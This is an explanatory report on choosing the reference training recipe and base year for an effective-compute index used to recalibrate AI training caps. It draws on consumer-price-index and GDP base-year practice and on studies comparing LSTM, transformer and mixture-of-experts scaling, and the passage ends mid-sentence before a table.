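# Choosing the reference architecture and base year for an effective-compute index of AI training

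## What is effective compute measured against?

The effective compute of an AI model is the amount of computation that a fixed training method, usually an older one, would have needed to produce an equally good model. Models have improved over the past decade because developers have used far more computation to train them and because researchers have found methods that get more out of each unit of computation. Effective compute combines both changes in one number, whereas a plain count of operations leaves out the improvement in methods.

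Forecasters use effective compute to extrapolate AI progress. Governments could also use it to adjust a training cap, which is a legal limit on the computation in a single training run. One proposed international agreement would set the cap at 10²⁴ operations. A fixed cap becomes less strict as methods improve, because the same number of operations yields a better model each year. To keep the cap equally strict, regulators would have to lower it in step with the gain in efficiency. They would need an index to measure that gain, and the index, like a price index, needs a base.

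### Operations, recipes and curves

The physical compute of a training run is the raw number of FLOP it uses. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives the common convention, which is to count the FLOP used to train the final version of a system and leave out earlier experiments and abandoned runs. For language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) follows earlier work in approximating the FLOP count as about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments that make up the training text). Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion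 tokens therefore takes about 10²⁴ FLOP.

Two teams can each spend 10²⁴ FLOP and get models of very different quality because their training recipes differ. A recipe consists of the architecture (the layout of the network), the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the data, the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), the numerical settings, and the rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data.

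Someone who holds the recipe fixed and trains a series of models with more and more compute can draw a scaling curve. The vertical axis usually shows loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, and loss falls as compute rises. Take three invented recipes and the compute that each needs, in arbitrary units, to reach a given loss:

| Loss | Old recipe | Middle recipe | New recipe |
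|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 500 | 200 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |

Each step down in loss requires ten times as much compute with every recipe, so the three curves are parallel on a logarithmic compute axis. The new recipe needs a fifth as much compute as the old one to reach any given loss, so its compute multiplier over the old recipe is 5. In general, the compute multiplier is the compute that the reference recipe needs to reach a given performance, divided by the compute that the new recipe needs. (Much of the literature calls this the "compute-equivalent gain".) Effective compute is physical compute times the multiplier. A run of 200 units with the new recipe has an effective compute of 1,000 units, because the old recipe would have needed 1,000 units to reach the same loss of 3.

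That last statement holds only relative to the old recipe. Against the middle recipe, the same run has a multiplier of 2.5 and an effective compute of 500 units. Against the new recipe itself, the multiplier is 1 and the effective compute is 200 units. The run and the resulting model are the same in all three cases. Only the reference recipe, the one whose efficiency the analyst sets to 1, differs, so a figure for effective compute has no meaning until somebody names that recipe.

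In real systems, the measured efficiency gain also depends on the baseline. In an OpenAI comparison of training efficiency, the transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) needs 61 times less compute than a 2014 system for English-to-French translation, but only 9 times less than a 2016 system. The second comparison also uses a larger transformer and a higher translation score, so the baseline isn't the only difference between the two figures. Even so, anyone quoting the transformer's efficiency gain has to say which system it is measured against.

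The parallel lines in the table are a simplification. In its newsletter *Gradient Updates*, Epoch AI explains effective compute with the same picture of a curve shifting to the left, then concedes that it is too simple. If the new recipe has a steeper curve than the old one, the multiplier grows with the amount of compute. A single multiplier then describes this scale-dependent gain only at one reference scale, meaning the amount of compute, or the performance level, at which the recipes are compared.

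### Constant FLOP, like constant dollars

Economists have a similar problem with money. A dollar bought more in 1970 than in 2020, so to compare incomes across the two years they convert both into "constant 2020 dollars", the sums that would buy the same goods at 2020 prices. OpenAI draws the same parallel, noting that a fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012 and so needs a similar adjustment. Unlike a dollar, though, a FLOP becomes worth more over time as recipes improve. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software.

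Forecasters have used units of this kind for some years. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI", a system with an economic impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, and gives the answer as a distribution over "2020 training FLOP requirements". The year affects the estimate itself, because for the hypotheses she weights most heavily, Cotra starts from a figure for how much computation the human brain does and raises it about tenfold to account for how sophisticated neural network architectures seemed as of 2020.

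Tom Davidson built his model of how fast AI might advance on top of Cotra's, and his full *Takeoff speeds report* contains an explicit definition. The size of a training run in "2020-FLOP" is the number of FLOP that developers would have needed to train a system with the same capabilities using 2020 algorithms. He breaks the quantity into three factors:

2020-FLOP = dollars spent on FLOP × FLOP per dollar × 2020-FLOP per FLOP

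The third factor is the compute multiplier, measured relative to 2020. For example, a developer who spends $100 million at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar gets 10²⁵ physical FLOP. If today's recipe is ten times as efficient as the 2020 recipe, the run counts as 10²⁶ 2020-FLOP.

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which introduces the version of the model that Epoch programmed for Davidson, uses a different base year and gives the compute required to automate all productive tasks in "2022 FLOP". Davidson's median guess is that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do virtually all the cognitive tasks humans can, would take 10³⁶ 2020-FLOP to train. If training recipes became three times as efficient each year, one 2022-FLOP equals nine 2020-FLOP, and the same requirement is about 1.1 × 10³⁵ 2022-FLOP. On Davidson's own, slower assumption that efficiency doubles every two and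 a half years, the conversion factor is about 1.7 and the requirement is about 5.7 × 10³⁵ 2022-FLOP. Converting between base years therefore requires an estimate of how much efficiency improved between them, and that estimate is uncertain.

### Lowering a cap in step with efficiency

Another Epoch AI forecasting tool, Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, keeps "physical FLOP" apart from "effective FLOP", the same total after an adjustment for algorithmic progress. A training cap has to be in physical FLOP, since those are the operations that an inspector can hope to count. Its purpose, however, is to hold down effective FLOP. Recalibration connects the two: regulators change the cap in physical FLOP to offset a measured gain in efficiency. Let the index be the compute multiplier of the best recipe in use, relative to the reference recipe. The rule is then

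new cap = old cap × (old index / new index)

Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and the index is 1 because developers still use the reference recipe. Researchers then find a recipe three times as efficient, so the index rises to 3 and the cap falls to 10²⁴ / 3, or about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. A developer who trains at the new cap with the new recipe has an effective compute of 3.3 × 10²³ × 3, or about 10²⁴ FLOP, so the best legal model is only as good as it was before the discovery.

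The arithmetic is easy, but the index is hard to get right. If the true gain is threefold but regulators measure only 1.5-fold, the cap falls to 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP, and developers can legally reach an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁴, twice the intended limit. If regulators measure a sixfold gain, the cap falls to 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, and the largest legal run reaches only half the intended limit.

### The historical estimate

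Such an index is usually said to have risen about threefold a year in the past, based on a historical estimate by Ho and colleagues. They collected published results for over 400 language models on three standard bodies of test text (two versions of WikiText, and Penn Treebank), and evaluated another 25 models themselves. The evaluations span 2012 to 2023. About 231 models had a known test score, publication date, parameter count and training dataset size. Ho and colleagues estimated the rate of progress by fitting an equation to these data, rather than by training old and new recipes side by side.

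The equation starts from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the loss that remains however large the model and the dataset, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow with time:

effective N = N × exp(a(Y − Y₀))

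effective D = D × exp(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year a model came out, Y₀ is the reference year, and a and b are the fitted rates of progress. Since physical compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute is physical compute times exp((a + b)(Y − Y₀)). This exponential is the compute multiplier, which equals 1 in the reference year and doubles every ln 2/(a + b) years.

"Algorithmic progress in language models" tested around 90 variants of its equation on data held out from the fit. The preferred variant gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute required to reach a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months, falling by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

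The interval for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, implies very different gains over nine years. A halving time of 14 months means a 1.8-fold gain each year, which compounds to a factor of about 200. A halving time of 5 months means a 5.3-fold gain each year, which compounds to about three million. Ho and colleagues' central figure for 2014 to 2023 is roughly 22,000. Physical compute grew about a millionfold in the same period, so effective compute grew some 22 billion-fold relative to 2014. They call this a naive extrapolation and point out that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of 22,000, or even of 10,000. This is partly because hardly anyone in 2014 trained a language model with enormous amounts of compute, so there are almost no models from that year to compare with later ones at that scale.

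The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out later improvements such as fine-tuning and step-by-step reasoning. It counts both better data and better algorithms as progress, and the equation cannot separate them. Other researchers have since challenged the figure, as Epoch AI recounts, so "three times a year" is a rough, contested historical average and a poor choice for a constant in a law.

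### A recipe and a year

The base takes a different form in each of these cases. OpenAI's longest series, for image recognition, starts from AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. AlexNet is a specific recipe that anyone can train again, and it has the value 1. By 2019, a newer model reached the same accuracy with 44 times less compute. Ho and colleagues use a year as the base. Efficiency in their equation depends only on the publication date, so the value 1 doesn't correspond to any particular recipe. Davidson's base of 2020 is even less specific, because he allows the experts of 2020 two to five years to experiment with the larger amount of compute and design a training run. His "2020 algorithms" therefore include tuning that nobody had done in 2020.

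A forecaster whose estimates span many orders of magnitude can tolerate that imprecision, but a regulator needs more precision to announce a new cap and defend it to a developer with a finished recipe and a large cluster. The regulator has to choose which training recipe gets the value 1 and which year's methods the number in the law refers to.

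## How do statistical agencies choose a base year, and what does the choice change?

Statistical agencies make similar choices when they publish a price index. A consumer price index (CPI) tracks the cost of a typical household's purchases, called the basket, and its value in any month is meaningful only relative to a base. The term "base year" can refer to any of three different periods, one of which has no effect on measured inflation.

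### Three reference periods

The definitions appear in IMF's *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series*, a chapter of the international manual for the officials who compile these indices:

- The weight reference period supplies the spending data that determine how much each product counts.
- The price reference period supplies the earlier prices with which statisticians compare today's prices.
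- The index reference period is the period in which the index equals 100.

The period that supplies the weights, the period that supplies the earlier prices and the period set to 100 can be years apart. For its 2025 update, the Australian Bureau of Statistics took its weights from the financial year 2023–24 but used September 2025 both for the earlier prices and as the month set to 100, according to its *Re-referencing and linking price indexes*. Britain's index still has 2015 = 100, although ONS, the British statistics office, uses each set of weights for one year at most. When Canada's series had 2002 = 100, it already consisted of nine successive baskets joined end to end, according to Statistics Canada's *Weights and Basket Updates*.

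An invented household that buys only bread and computing time shows what each period does.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a loaf | $1.00 | $1.20 | $1.60 |
| Price of an hour of computing | $10 | $5 | $2 |
| Loaves bought | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hours bought | 10 | 30 | 100 |

Suppose the agency surveyed the household's spending in 2020, so the basket is 100 loaves and 10 hours. That basket costs $200 in 2020, $170 in 2022 and $180 in 2024. To turn the three sums into an index, the agency picks one year to equal 100:

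| Index reference period | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | Change from 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 = 100 | 100 | 85 | 90 | +5.9% |
| 2022 = 100 | 117.6 | 100 | 105.9 | +5.9% |
| 2024 = 100 | 111.1 | 94.4 | 100 | +5.9% |

Every number in the series changes, but inflation between 2022 and 2024 is 5.9% in each row.

If the agency had surveyed the household in 2022 instead, the basket would be 100 loaves and 30 hours of computing. That basket cost $270 in 2022 and $220 in 2024, a fall of 18.5%. The price of each item is the same as before, but changing the weight reference period has turned inflation into deflation because the newer basket contains three times as much computing, which was getting cheaper, and the same amount of bread, which was getting more expensive.

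The price reference period makes no difference if the agency holds the quantities in the basket fixed, because the ratio of the basket's costs in 2022 and 2024 stays the same. It can matter when the agency works with shares of spending, as agencies often do. In 2020 the household spent half its money on bread and half on computing. An agency using 2022 as its price reference period can adjust those shares for the price changes since 2020, which raises bread's share to 71% and again gives inflation of 5.9%. The IMF manual calls this a Lowe index. The agency can instead leave the shares at half each, which gives a Young index. The price of bread rose by a third between 2022 and 2024 and the price of computing fell by 60%, so this index falls by 13.3%.

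The manual's preferred option is a third kind of index, which uses spending data from both periods being compared. One example is the Fisher index, the geometric mean of the indexes calculated with the earlier and later baskets. From 2022 to 2024, the household's prices fell by 18.5% with the 2022 basket and by 42% with the 2024 basket, so the Fisher index falls by 31%. The order in this example (Lowe highest, then Young, then an index that uses both baskets) also appears in the Danish, American and New Zealand price data that the manual reviews. However, an agency can't compute a Fisher index for 2024 until it has the 2024 spending survey, which arrives after people need the 2024 figure.

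### Changing the scale and changing the weights

Eurostat's *Short-term business statistics* (2024), an explainer from the EU's statistical office, distinguishes re-referencing, which rescales a series so that a new period equals 100, from rebasing, which brings in new weights. Agencies can do either alone but usually do both together. Statistics Canada, however, uses "rebasing" for the rescaling.

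Re-referencing an index means multiplying its older figures by a single conversion factor. Australia's index for clothing and footwear stood at 101.5 in the September quarter of 2025 on the old scale, where the year 2011–12 equals 100. On the new scale, where the month of September 2025 equals 100, the same quarter is 99.96, the average of its three months. Dividing 99.96 by 101.5 gives a conversion factor of 0.98483. The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) multiplies every older figure by that factor, so the December quarter of 2022 goes from 99.0 to 97.50. Clothing and footwear prices rose by 2.5% between the two quarters on either scale. Small differences can appear in the last decimal place because the ABS rounds the published numbers, but it doesn't count these differences as revisions.

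Sometimes an agency re-references an index because it would otherwise lose information. The ABS publishes its indices to two decimal places, and its index for audio, visual and computing equipment has a long downward trend because the technology keeps improving. If such an index fell to 0.50, the smallest visible movement would be 2%. Rescaling it to 100 makes smaller movements visible again.

The EU's harmonised index, which the European Central Bank uses to judge whether prices are stable, moved from 2015 = 100 to 2025 = 100 in January 2026. Eiglsperger, Bodnár and colleagues (2026), in *What's new in the HICP*, found that annual inflation for the euro area changed by at most 0.1 percentage points, all of it from rounding. The same release introduced a new classification of products, which could also have changed the overall rate. Statisticians prevented that by spreading any difference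 across the components, so the components' own rates were revised. The annual rate for unprocessed food moved by as much as 1.2 percentage points in some months because some chilled and frozen food was reclassified, not because the base year changed.

India changed both the scale and the weights of its consumer price index. The Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation's *First Press Release of Consumer Price Index on Base 2024=100* (2026), issued on 12 February 2026, uses a basket and weights from a 2023–24 household survey. The weight of food fell from about 42.6% in the old series, which had a 2012 base, to about 36.8%, according to the news site ThePrint. But overall inflation hardly changed. Business Today (2026) reports that monthly inflation in the old and new series differed by between −0.16 and +0.34 percentage points from February to December 2025, and that the differences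 averaged almost zero.

Food inflation was −2.71% in the old series in December 2025 and 2.13% in the new one a month later. Ministry officials told reporters that the two figures aren't comparable, and attributed the jump to new weights, wider market coverage, better product specifications and price collection on tablets. Because these changes all happened at once, the two figures alone don't show how much the weights contributed. Eurostat's *Base year* (2024) explains that growth rates would ideally be the same before and after a change of base, but that statistical institutes often update their methods at the same time.

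### What agencies look for in a base

Eurostat advises choosing a "normal" or "average" year, one without major economic disturbances or structural changes. However, EU rules for business statistics fix the base years in advance as those ending in 0 or 5, which makes countries easier to compare but leaves no room for judgement. The two principles conflicted in 2020, which was due to be a base year but fell during the Covid-19 pandemic. Eurostat used 2021 instead. It explains that new legislation had delayed the regular update, and that the 2020 results were in many respects atypical, whereas weights should suit a longer period.

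The IMF manual recommends taking earlier prices from a full year rather than a single month, at least for indices that agencies update infrequently. In any one month, some seasonal products are unavailable or unusually expensive. A fruit that nobody sells in January still has an average price for the year. The manual also advises against using an unusual month as the index reference period, because the first movements away from 100 give a distorted impression. The household example shows that only the impression is distorted. Australia now goes against this advice by using September 2025 for both purposes, though its weights still come from a full year.

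Data quality also limits the choice of base year. An agency can't know which products to price until it has processed a survey of household spending, so the weights are always out of date when they enter the index. Eurostat allows a lag of up to three years after the end of the base year. The survey may also be wrong. Statistics Canada notes that households tend to report less spending on alcohol and tobacco than retailers' sales and excise tax receipts imply, so it checks the survey against those sources. For each product, it also compares the change in quantity with the change in price to see whether the new weights are believable.

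How often to update depends on which period is at issue. Agencies renew weights fairly often:

- The IMF manual recommends new weights at least every five years.
- Canada used to take four to five years and moved to every two years with its 2011 basket.
- India's ministry hopes to revise its base every five years, with the next household survey planned for 2027–28.

However, ABS advises against joining new weights to an old series more than once a year, because seasonal swings could bias the result. The index reference period changes much less often. Statistics Netherlands' *Consumer price index from 2026* describes changing it about once every ten years as customary, and the EU index base years listed in Statistics Poland's *Harmonized Indices of Consumer Prices (HICP)* (1996, 2005, 2015 and then 2025) fit that pattern. ABS keeps such changes rare because they inconvenience anyone whose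 contract refers to the index, and because rescaling a long series can destroy some of its historical detail.

Agencies try to make changes to the base year or weights easy to follow. Eurostat's release on inflation in November 2025, reposted by Kurzy.cz as *Annual inflation stable at 2.1% in the euro area*, gave advance notice that the EU index would move to 2025 = 100 on 4 February 2026. Statistics Netherlands left its published 2015 = 100 series unchanged. ABS promised a full list of its conversion factors, which differ for every product group and city. Under the IMF manual, agencies changing weights collect prices for both the old and new baskets during an overlap year and use them to calculate the link factor that joins the two series.

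### What happens when the base is old

The effects described so far are a fraction of a percentage point, or a few points for food. They become much larger when one product's price collapses and the weights are out of date. The best-known case is in the American national accounts, which measure output rather than prices. "Real" gross domestic product (GDP) is a country's output with price changes removed. Until 1996, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Economic Analysis calculated it by valuing each year's quantities at the prices of a single base year.

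We can treat the bread-and-computing household as a whole economy. At 2020 prices, its output grew from $200 in 2020 to $1,100 in 2024, a factor of 5.5. At 2024 prices, the value of the same loaves and hours grew from $180 to $360, a factor of 2.

Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, did the calculation for the real economy. Karl Whelan, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, recomputed US growth for a single year, 1998, with the prices of four different base years:

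| Base year for prices | US growth in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

Measured at 1970 prices, the American economy grew by 37% in 1998, a figure no economist believes. Computers are the main reason it is so high. From the mid-1980s, the Bureau of Economic Analysis adjusted computer prices for quality, so that a machine twice as powerful at the same price counted as a fall in price. The adjusted prices fell steeply and the quantities rose steeply. At 1970 prices, computers therefore make up an enormous share of 1998 output, and they were also the fastest-growing part.

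Suppose computers make up 1% of output at today's prices and their quantity grows by 50% a year, while everything else grows by 2%. Measured at today's prices, total output grows by about 2.5%. If computers were a hundred times as expensive in the base year and all other prices were the same, computers make up about half of output at base-year prices, and total growth is about 26%.

Whelan warns that his table understates the problem because he used broader product categories than the bureau, and some of them already had updated prices built in. At 1992 prices, his method gives growth of 5.5% for 1998, while the bureau's unpublished figure was 6.6%.

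The bureau used to deal with this by moving the base year forward every five years. That improved the recent figures but made the older ones worse, because later prices give almost no weight to the computers of earlier decades. Each move also lowered growth figures by a predictable amount. In Whelan's table, replacing 1990 prices with 1995 prices lowers 1998 growth by two percentage points.

He also has a more basic objection, which applies to any base year: "What's so special about year b?" The computers that Americans bought in 1998 would have been worth a huge amount at 1992 prices, but Americans would never have bought that many at those prices, so the calculation values a situation that could not have arisen.

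Since 1996 the bureau has computed each year's growth from the prices of that year and the year before, and then multiplied the yearly rates together. Growth in 1998 therefore no longer depends on the base year. The published figures still carry a label such as "chained 1992 dollars", but 1992 is now only the index reference period, the year in which real and nominal output are equal. Under the old method, the base year also supplied the prices used to calculate growth.

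Output grows faster when measured at the prices of the beginning year than at those of the final year, because people buy more of whatever has become cheaper. Economists now call this the Gerschenkron effect. Its first careful statement is usually credited to Gerschenkron (1951), in *A dollar index of Soviet machinery output, 1927-28 to 1937*, a report for the RAND Corporation. The report concerns Soviet machinery, but its best-known figures are for American machinery, as Dikhanov (1999) points out in *A Critique of CIA Estimates of Soviet Performance from the Gerschenkron Perspective*. With 1899 = 100, American machinery output in 1939 comes to 1,542 at 1899 prices and 198 at 1939 prices, which imply growth of 7.1% and 1.7% a year respectively over the forty years.

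Gerschenkron thought that averaging 1,542 and 198, which gives a geometric mean of about 553, only disguised the gap between two different economies. Whelan and the IMF manual are more favourable to the geometric mean. Part of the disagreement comes from how far apart the years are. The bureau takes its average between neighbouring years, when prices have had little time to drift apart, while Gerschenkron compared two years four decades apart.

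Even a ten-year-old base can distort measured growth. Dikhanov cites American manufacturing output between 1977 and 1987, which grew by 4.7% a year at 1977 prices but by 1.6% at 1987 prices. For business equipment between 1959 and 1987, the rates are 26.1% a year at 1959 prices and 4.7% at 1987 prices. Over those 28 years, the first rate compounds to more than 600-fold growth and the second to less than fourfold.

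### The counterparts in an index of effective compute

Each of the three reference periods has a rough counterpart in AI:

| Price index | Effective-compute index |
|---|---|
| Index reference period | The recipe whose efficiency equals 1 |
| Weight reference period | The tasks and the scale at which analysts compare recipes |
| Price reference period | The older recipe that analysts compare with the new one |

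The first match is close, because changing which recipe equals 1 is pure re-referencing. In the earlier invented example, setting the new recipe to 1 instead of the old recipe changes the three values from 1, 2 and 5 to 0.2, 0.4 and 1, but the ratios between them stay the same. The Australian rounding problem also applies, because an index of the compute needed for a fixed result that starts at 100 and falls threefold a year would be about 0.005 after nine years.

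A price index with 2015 = 100 can compare this month's prices with last year's. Similarly, an effective-compute index can set one training recipe to 1 and compare new recipes with a different one. Suppose a 2020 recipe equals 1 and earlier tests put a 2024 recipe at 8. A laboratory then trains a new recipe beside the 2024 one and finds that the new one needs a third of the compute. Its value is 3 × 8 = 24, although nobody has trained it beside the 2020 recipe. A direct comparison with the 2020 recipe would also give 24 if the recipes' scaling curves were all parallel, but could give a quite different value if they weren't.

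The analogy with a price index is weakest for the weights. A statistical agency can observe what households spend and weight bread and computing by their shares of spending. No survey supplies such shares for the tasks AI models do, so somebody has to choose the weights. If a new recipe needs a tenth of the old compute to reach a given level in programming and half of it in translation, its multiplier, as a weighted geometric mean, is 4.5 when the two tasks count equally and 7.2 when programming counts for 80%. The historical estimate of threefold a year gives all the weight to predicting the next word in a few standard bodies of text.

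Scale has no real equivalent in a CPI. The price per loaf of bread is roughly the same whether a household buys one or three, and the weights average the price changes of many products. When a gain depends on scale, choosing the reference scale means picking a point on a curve, even for a single task, unless the analyst decides to average over several points.

An old base does not always exaggerate AI progress, even though it exaggerates growth in Whelan's table of output quantities. A compute multiplier is closer to the inverse of a price, since it measures how much less compute a given result now takes. For prices, an old base can understate the change. The household's 2020 basket shows prices falling 10% between 2020 and 2024, while its 2024 basket shows a fall of 67%, because by 2024 the household was buying far more of what had become cheap. Similarly, a comparison at the modest scale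 of the base year will understate the gain at today's scale if new recipes have their largest advantage in very large training runs, and overstate it if their advantage shrinks with scale.

Price statisticians cannot observe what a 1998 computer would have cost in 1970, but AI researchers who still have the code and data for an old training recipe can run it again today, even at a scale its inventors never tried. Whelan's objection still applies to the result, because a comparison at 10²⁴ FLOP uses the 2014 recipe for a training run that nobody would have attempted in 2014.

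## How far does measured progress depend on the reference architecture?

To see how the choice of reference affects measured progress, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained the architecture that dominated language modelling before 2017 on the same text as two versions of its successor, the transformer. Their results imply that a series of recent models improves by about 63% a year when measured against the old architecture, but not at all when measured against a plain modern transformer.

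### The experiment

The older architecture is the LSTM, or long short-term memory network. It reads a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The transformer, introduced in 2017, processes all the tokens of a passage at once and relates each one to the others. Gundlach and colleagues trained three recipes:

- an LSTM, with settings based on good practice just before the transformer appeared
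- a "retro" transformer, close to the design of 2017
- a "modern" transformer, which replaces four parts of the retro recipe with later versions (the activation function, the normalization, the way the model encodes word order, and the schedule for the learning rate).

The experiments covered each recipe at eight model sizes. The LSTMs had between 1.6 and 11.2 million parameters and the transformers between 1.6 and 29 million, far fewer than commercial models with hundreds of billions. All the models were trained on the same collection of web text, with the same tokenizer and 40 tokens per parameter, and each recipe got the same amount of tuning. The whole project ran on eight GPUs.

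For each recipe, Gundlach and colleagues then fitted a scaling curve to the best runs:

L − 1.9 = k × C^(−s)

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent s measures how steeply the rest of the loss falls as compute rises. It is 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's loss falls more steeply. The LSTM needs about 6 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach 4.4. With these fitted exponents, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

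The two transformers have almost the same exponent. The modern one is more efficient by a roughly constant factor, which was only about 1.3 in the first version of the paper. The revised version notes that the factor is 2.7 when measured from individual training runs instead of fitted curves. Testing the later improvements one at a time and multiplying the gains gives 3.5, according to Forethought's August 2026 commentary, *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. The improvements overlap, so each one's contribution depends on the recipe it is added to. An index built by multiplying separate test results would therefore overstate the combined gain in this case.

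### One series of models, two growth rates

The 63% and the 0% both refer to mixture-of-experts models. An ordinary, or "dense", transformer uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can have far more parameters for the same computation.

Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers training a series of modern mixture-of-experts models, each with more compute than the one before. From earlier publications, they estimate that such a model needs half as much compute as a dense transformer, and they treat that factor of 2 as the same at every scale. The advantage over an LSTM, however, widens as the runs get larger. If it starts at 100, a number chosen only for illustration, the multipliers develop like this:

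| Reference recipe | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100 | 163 | 266 | 433 | 63% |
| Dense transformer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0% |

The developers use the same recipe throughout these three years and only increase the compute. An index with the LSTM as its reference counts that increase as an efficiency gain, because the LSTM would have used the extra compute poorly.

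Replacing the LSTM with a dense transformer as the reference recipe changes the measured growth rate, because their scaling curves have different slopes. The change is therefore a rebasing, whereas it would be only a re-referencing if the curves were parallel.

The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates an extreme alternative, in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. With 100 units of compute, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 has no effect until compute also increases. An analyst who assumed the usual formula would see capability rising faster than compute and credit the difference to a stream of new algorithms, even if one old algorithm was still producing the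 gains.

### How reliable is the LSTM curve?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the case against the usual formula as conclusive. Epoch AI's newsletter is more cautious. Its author gives the result a lot of weight but doesn't want to rely too heavily on one paper, and objects mainly to the extrapolation. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues therefore have to extend the LSTM's curve by more than five orders of magnitude to reach the largest training runs of 2023, which used about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP on the trend they follow.

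A small error in a fitted exponent greatly changes the estimated advantage over a wide range of compute. With the fitted exponents, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows 87-fold when the transformer's compute rises by five orders of magnitude. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.072 instead of 0.067, the advantage would grow only 29-fold, and if it were 0.062, 316-fold.

In the current version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360× from 2012 to 2023, relative to an LSTM, down from 6,930× in the first version. Their sensitivity analysis for the current figure gives a range of 485× to 35,860×, and a less constrained version gives 17× to 2.16 million×. Over eleven years, 3,360× is a gain of about 2.1-fold a year, and the narrower range corresponds to 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year.

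Gundlach and colleagues compare their total with the historical estimate of 22,000× and conclude that they can account for most of it. They date that estimate to 2012–2023, but Ho and colleagues gave it for 2014–2023. At Ho and colleagues' rate of about 2.8-fold a year, the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 would give a gain of more than 80,000×, so the unexplained part is larger than the comparison suggests.

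The LSTM may also have been trained with poor settings. Gundlach and colleagues lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9 by turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that a full search for good settings at every size might give the LSTM a steeper curve. The transformer's exponent also varies between studies. Other researchers found values from 0.092 to 0.106 in a similar experiment, close to 0.093, but Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 using a different tokenizer and different data.

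Published results provide a check on the size of the transformer's advantage at one point on the curve. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) use the translation scores in the original transformer paper to estimate a gain of 20× to 50×. The best earlier English-to-French system took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and the smaller transformer did about as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a gain of more than 20×. A larger transformer matched an ensemble of older models that had used about 50 times as much compute. Ho and colleagues attribute 60× to the same change, and the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper extrapolates to 91× for the compute levels of 2017. The three methods agree to within a factor of about five, which supports the claim that the gain was already well above 6× by 2017. They can't confirm the slope over the next several orders of magnitude of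 compute, where nobody has trained a competitive LSTM.

### Mixture-of-experts models may also gain with scale

The 0% growth rate has a different weakness because it rests on an assumption. Gundlach and colleagues never trained a mixture-of-experts model, because such models are hard to run and measure at small sizes. They took a factor of 2 from a cautious reading of other people's comparisons and assumed that it stays constant, which gives zero growth.

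Forethought cites two studies that contradict this assumption. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates that mixture-of-experts models are 7 times as efficient as dense ones at 10²² FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates that they are 20 times as efficient at only 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. In their revised paper, Gundlach and colleagues accept that newer ways of scaling the number of experts might depend on scale, but reply that these methods fall outside the period they study.

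Sanderson and colleagues also class mixture-of-experts as an innovation that helps mainly at large scale, and estimate the gain at 7× to 11×. The lower figure comes from an experiment that held computation per token equal. The upper figure comes from comparing the training time of two large models, DeepSeek-V3 (2.8 million processor-hours) and Llama 3.1 405B (30.8 million), which were trained on different chips and differ in many other ways.

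If these studies are right, the growth rate against a dense transformer is above zero, but the choice of reference would still matter just as much. The multiplier over an LSTM is the multiplier over a dense transformer times the dense transformer's own multiplier over the LSTM. Suppose the multiplier over the dense transformer grew by 20% a year and the dense transformer's multiplier over the LSTM still grew by 63%. Measured progress would then be 20% a year against the dense transformer and about 96% against the LSTM. The two rates differ because the LSTM and the dense transformer have different slopes, so better mixture-of-experts models would not close the gap.

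Gains can also shrink with scale. Sanderson and colleagues trained a small language model of about 50 million parameters and a larger one of about 110 million, changing one part of the recipe at a time. They measured each compute multiplier relative to the unmodified model of the same size:

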